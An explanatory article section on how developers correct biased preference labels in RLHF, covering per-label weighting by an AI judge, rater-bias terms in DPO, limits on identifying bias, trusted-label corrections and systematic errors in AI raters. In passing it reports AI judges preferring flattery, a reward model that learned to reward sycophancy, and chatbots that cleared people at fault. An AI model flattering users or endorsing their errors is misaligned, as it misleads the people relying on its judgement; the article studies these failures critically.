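Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use an AI judge to estimate how likely each label is to reflect a bias, then make the suspect labels count for less. They add one term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = logistic(β × (A's score − B's score))

Here β measures how reliably raters choose the answer with the higher score. (It is not the optimisation strength, which has the same letter.) Developers usually use one β for every label, but Horter and colleagues calculate it for each label separately:

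β = logistic(*k* × (θ − *D*))

*D* is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a bias influenced the label. β is 0.5 when *D* equals θ, and *k* sets how steeply β falls around that point. With the invented values *k* = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with a *D* of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a *D* of 0.8 gets 0.05. When two answers have equal scores, the first label changes those scores about 20 times as much as the second.

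The judge's assessment depends on the rater's answer as well as the question, so a rater who avoids the trap in a tricky question keeps almost full influence. This is sensible because such labels are probably among the most useful in the dataset.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions that psychologists and computer scientists had designed to trigger errors in reasoning. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases. CogBias has about 30,000 cases covering 30 biases, and the researchers used 29 of those biases. The Linda problem is a well-known example of such a reasoning error. People read that Linda is outspoken and studied philosophy, and most then judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

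For each question, Horter and colleagues paired the correct answer with one that showed the bias. They generated three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer, trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. Before this training, the language model answered 42.4% of the CogBias test questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy after training with the 3-to-1 mix of labels and with two other mixes.

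| Biased labels for each correct label | Same β for every label | β from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Changing a single β shared by all the labels doesn't help, because it weakens the correct label as much as the three biased ones. With the invented values above, three biased labels at 0.05 together have less influence than one correct label at 0.95. On BRU, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for the alternatives, though the test had only 21 questions.

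The results depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 kinds of bias on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the method improved accuracy by more than 80 percentage points over ordinary training. For the four on which the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. On CogBias, the researchers also used 20 examples with known answers for each kind of bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where they were consistently wrong.

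None of the labels in these experiments came from people, and logic or statistics could show which were wrong. Neither can show what the woman in the care-home example owes her father. An AI judge that prefers flattery, as three did in earlier tests, might treat the critical labels as the biased ones and weaken them. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI overrules people's stated preferences, but say they reinterpret preferences only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That defence is weaker for moral judgement, where several of the best-known experiments have failed to replicate.

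### Estimating what each rater favours

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, do without a judge but require the developer to name the trait that biases the raters. Their method, Bias-Adjusted DPO, extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an AI system on preference labels without a separate reward model. It gives each rater a number, *b*, for how strongly that rater favours the trait:

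chance that a rater prefers A to B = logistic(A's score − B's score + *b* × (*t*ᴀ − *t*ʙ))

An answer's *t* is 1 if it has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. When both answers have the trait, or neither does, *b* drops out and the label counts in full as evidence of quality. When only one answer has it, a label that follows the rater's leaning has less influence on training, and a label that goes against it has more.

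Ferrara and colleagues first tested this with simulated raters whose leanings they had chosen. They signed AI responses with names that suggested a gender and a race. Systems that had used women's names about half the time did so about 96% of the time after ordinary DPO. Across both traits and two models, the new method removed 81% to 95% of the shift. Its estimates of each rater's leaning closely matched the true values, but a simpler version with one *b* for everyone produced almost the same trained system. Only the raters' average leaning can affect the system, because it is not given information about who gave which label.

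They also used labels from 227 real raters, with answer length as the trait. Ordinary DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer on average (a token is a word or part of one), and the new method removed about half of that increase. It is hard to say whether half is the right amount, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

### Why the labels can't settle what counts as bias

Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels determine the raters' leanings only up to a common offset. If every rater's *b* rises by some amount and the score of every answer with the trait falls by the same amount, the predicted labels don't change. In the muscle example, where the trait is agreement with the user, several combinations of leanings and scores therefore explain equally well why 38% of labels favour the correction.

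| Correction's true lead | Raters' shared pull towards agreement | Labels favouring the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 38% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 38% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 38% |

The raters have a strong bias in the first row and none in the last, where the agreeing answer is better. Ten million more labels would not help a developer tell which row is correct. The labels could show that one rater's bias is 1 higher than another's, but not whether the two values are 2 and 1 or 0.5 and −0.5.

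The developer therefore has to choose the offset. By default, training with the new method leaves the trait about as common as before, so any bias the system already had remains. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed has the same limitation. A developer can instead set a target. In another experiment, Ferrara and colleagues took a system that almost always used women's names and brought it back to using them about 50% of the time, without any labels from raters. Half is an obvious target for names, but there is no comparable figure for how often a chatbot should tell people that they have done nothing wrong.

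The developer also has to decide which traits count as bias, and any trait it doesn't count as bias stays in the system. Correcting one bias can strengthen another. In an experiment in Lamparth's *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a penalty on length shortened a model's answers as intended but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Lamparth proves that a successful correction, a switch to another bias and an overcorrection can look identical on the data a developer uses to check the reward model. The difference may appear only in the answers the system gives after training.

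A cleverer formula is unlikely to solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that we can't tell from behaviour alone how much of it comes from what people want and how much from their mistakes in pursuing it. A rater who always picks the reassuring answer may want to comfort people, or may value honesty but be avoiding unpaid work. Favouring simple explanations isn't enough either, because some simple explanations would still lead a machine to serve people badly. Someone has to go beyond observation and assume something about what people value or how they go wrong.

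### Where the missing information could come from

Removing an error that all raters share requires information from outside their labels, such as labels from a group with different interests. Suppose people with nothing at stake compare the two answers about muscle, and 73% choose the correction. The log-odds of choosing it are 1 for this group and −0.5 for the ordinary raters, who therefore have an extra pull of 1.5 towards agreement. With about a hundred labels from each group, that figure would have a margin of error of roughly 0.6. This assumes that the group with nothing at stake has no pull of its own, which is more plausible when the error comes from a wish to avoid paperwork than when it comes from a popular misconception.

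The developer could correct the labels without collecting them all again. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines many cheap AI labels with a few trusted human labels. It compares the two kinds on the same examples and uses the difference to correct the rest. The same approach might work with hurried and careful raters, though this is an untested inference. Suppose hurried raters prefer the reassuring answer in 62% of a large dataset. In a random sample of 500 comparisons from that dataset, they prefer it in 61%, while careful raters with nothing at stake prefer it in 45%. Subtracting the 16-point gap from 62% gives a corrected figure of 46% for the whole dataset.

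A small trusted sample is noisy, so Frankel and colleagues leave in some of the bias when correcting it fully would add too much noise. Their method treats the human labels as the truth, as does *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), which defines bias as any departure of AI labels from human preferences. If the people who give the trusted labels share an error, both methods preserve it.

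Where verified facts exist, they avoid that problem. A textbook can settle the question about muscle, and a library search can expose an invented reference. Later outcomes, such as a tribunal ordering the landlord to return the deposit, can reveal harms that raters couldn't have known about. But outcomes take time and have many causes. If the woman in the care-home example later regrets not visiting her father, the chatbot's answer may have had little to do with it.

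Judgements made on reflection come closest to the standard in the definition of bounded ethicality. A developer could show raters some of their old comparisons weeks later, giving them plenty of time and not requiring an unpaid explanation. The form should hide their first choice so that they don't try to defend it. This might correct a label distorted by the rater's stake in the choice, but it would do little about a mistaken belief that the rater still holds.

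### Replacing people with AI raters

An AI rater can make errors in a consistent direction even though it doesn't have the financial pressures or fatigue that can distort human labels. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small open models for social-desirability bias, a tendency to give the answer that seems most acceptable instead of the most accurate one. The test used six tweet-labelling tasks and four versions of the instructions.

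The models made different kinds of errors. Zephyr missed 72.9% of offensive tweets but wrongly flagged only 3.1% of inoffensive ones. On hate speech, Mistral wrongly flagged 60.4% of harmless tweets and Qwen 53.3%. All three models made opinions on abortion look milder than they were. Opposition to abortion appeared in 67.5% of the tweets in that task, but the models found it in only 27.9% to 43.9% with the basic instructions.

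None of the alternative instructions fixed the errors across models. Telling Mistral to care about safety and fairness lowered its estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 37.1%, further from the true figure. Asking it to reason first raised the estimate to 53.9%, but the same instruction made Qwen's estimate worse.

Summary figures can hide such errors. Zephyr correctly estimated that 43.0% of the tweets in the hate-speech task were hateful, but only because two errors cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. Kotte recommends checking an AI rater against 50 to 100 examples with trusted labels. That is enough to catch a model that misses most offensive tweets, but not to measure its miss rate precisely. In a sample of 100 with about 43 hateful tweets, the estimated miss rate would have a margin of error of around 14 percentage points.

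The three models are small and old by current standards, so these error rates are weak evidence about the best systems. The audit also can't show that training caused the errors, because the models differed in several ways. It measured accuracy against the dataset's existing human labels, so a model that avoided an error the human raters shared would have scored lower for it.

Using a panel of different models helps less than the number of models suggests, because their errors overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the errors of ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would provide less information than five independent ones. The most accurate judges shared more of their errors, even when they came from different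 companies. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) also found that AI models agreed with one another more than with human labels.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. A developer therefore still needs trusted labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) cites a proof that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction for the judge's bias can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

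### Whether a model can escape its raters' blind spots

A developer can stop a reward model from learning some human biases if it knows what to forbid. The reward model in *From Constitutions to Control* scores an answer on a list of named behaviours and adds up the scores, giving each behaviour its own weight. That model had learned to reward sycophancy, and the researchers also trained a version in which undesirable behaviours could not have a positive weight. This method again requires the developer to declare what counts as bias. If the list doesn't include neglecting relatives, the model can't penalise an answer for leaving out the father.

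A model might also avoid its raters' errors without such a rule, because it learns from far more than their labels. In the experiments by Horter and colleagues, a small judge could recognise many reasoning errors, presumably because it had learned from text that explains them. Text may also help a model recognise moral blind spots. People can often see a conflict of interest in others that they miss in themselves, and in much of what they write they are judging someone else's conduct. The Reddit readers who found the writers at fault, for example, had no personal stake. A model that has learned from onlookers like them could in principle correct the errors people make when judging themselves, but not errors that the onlookers share.

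Having such material available is not enough, since the AI models that Cheng and colleagues tested still cleared about half of those writers. But the models were answering as advisers, and they might do better if a developer asked them to look for biased labels.

Researchers could test this with the care-home answers and others like them. One group of raters would have to write an unpaid explanation whenever they chose the critical answer, and another group would not. An AI judge would then estimate how likely each label from the first group was to be biased, without seeing any from the second. Researchers would look at its estimates for the comparisons where the two groups differed. If the judge rated mostly reassuring labels as likely to be biased, the weighting method might work for moral judgements too. If it rated mostly critical labels that way, using its estimates would make the data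 worse.
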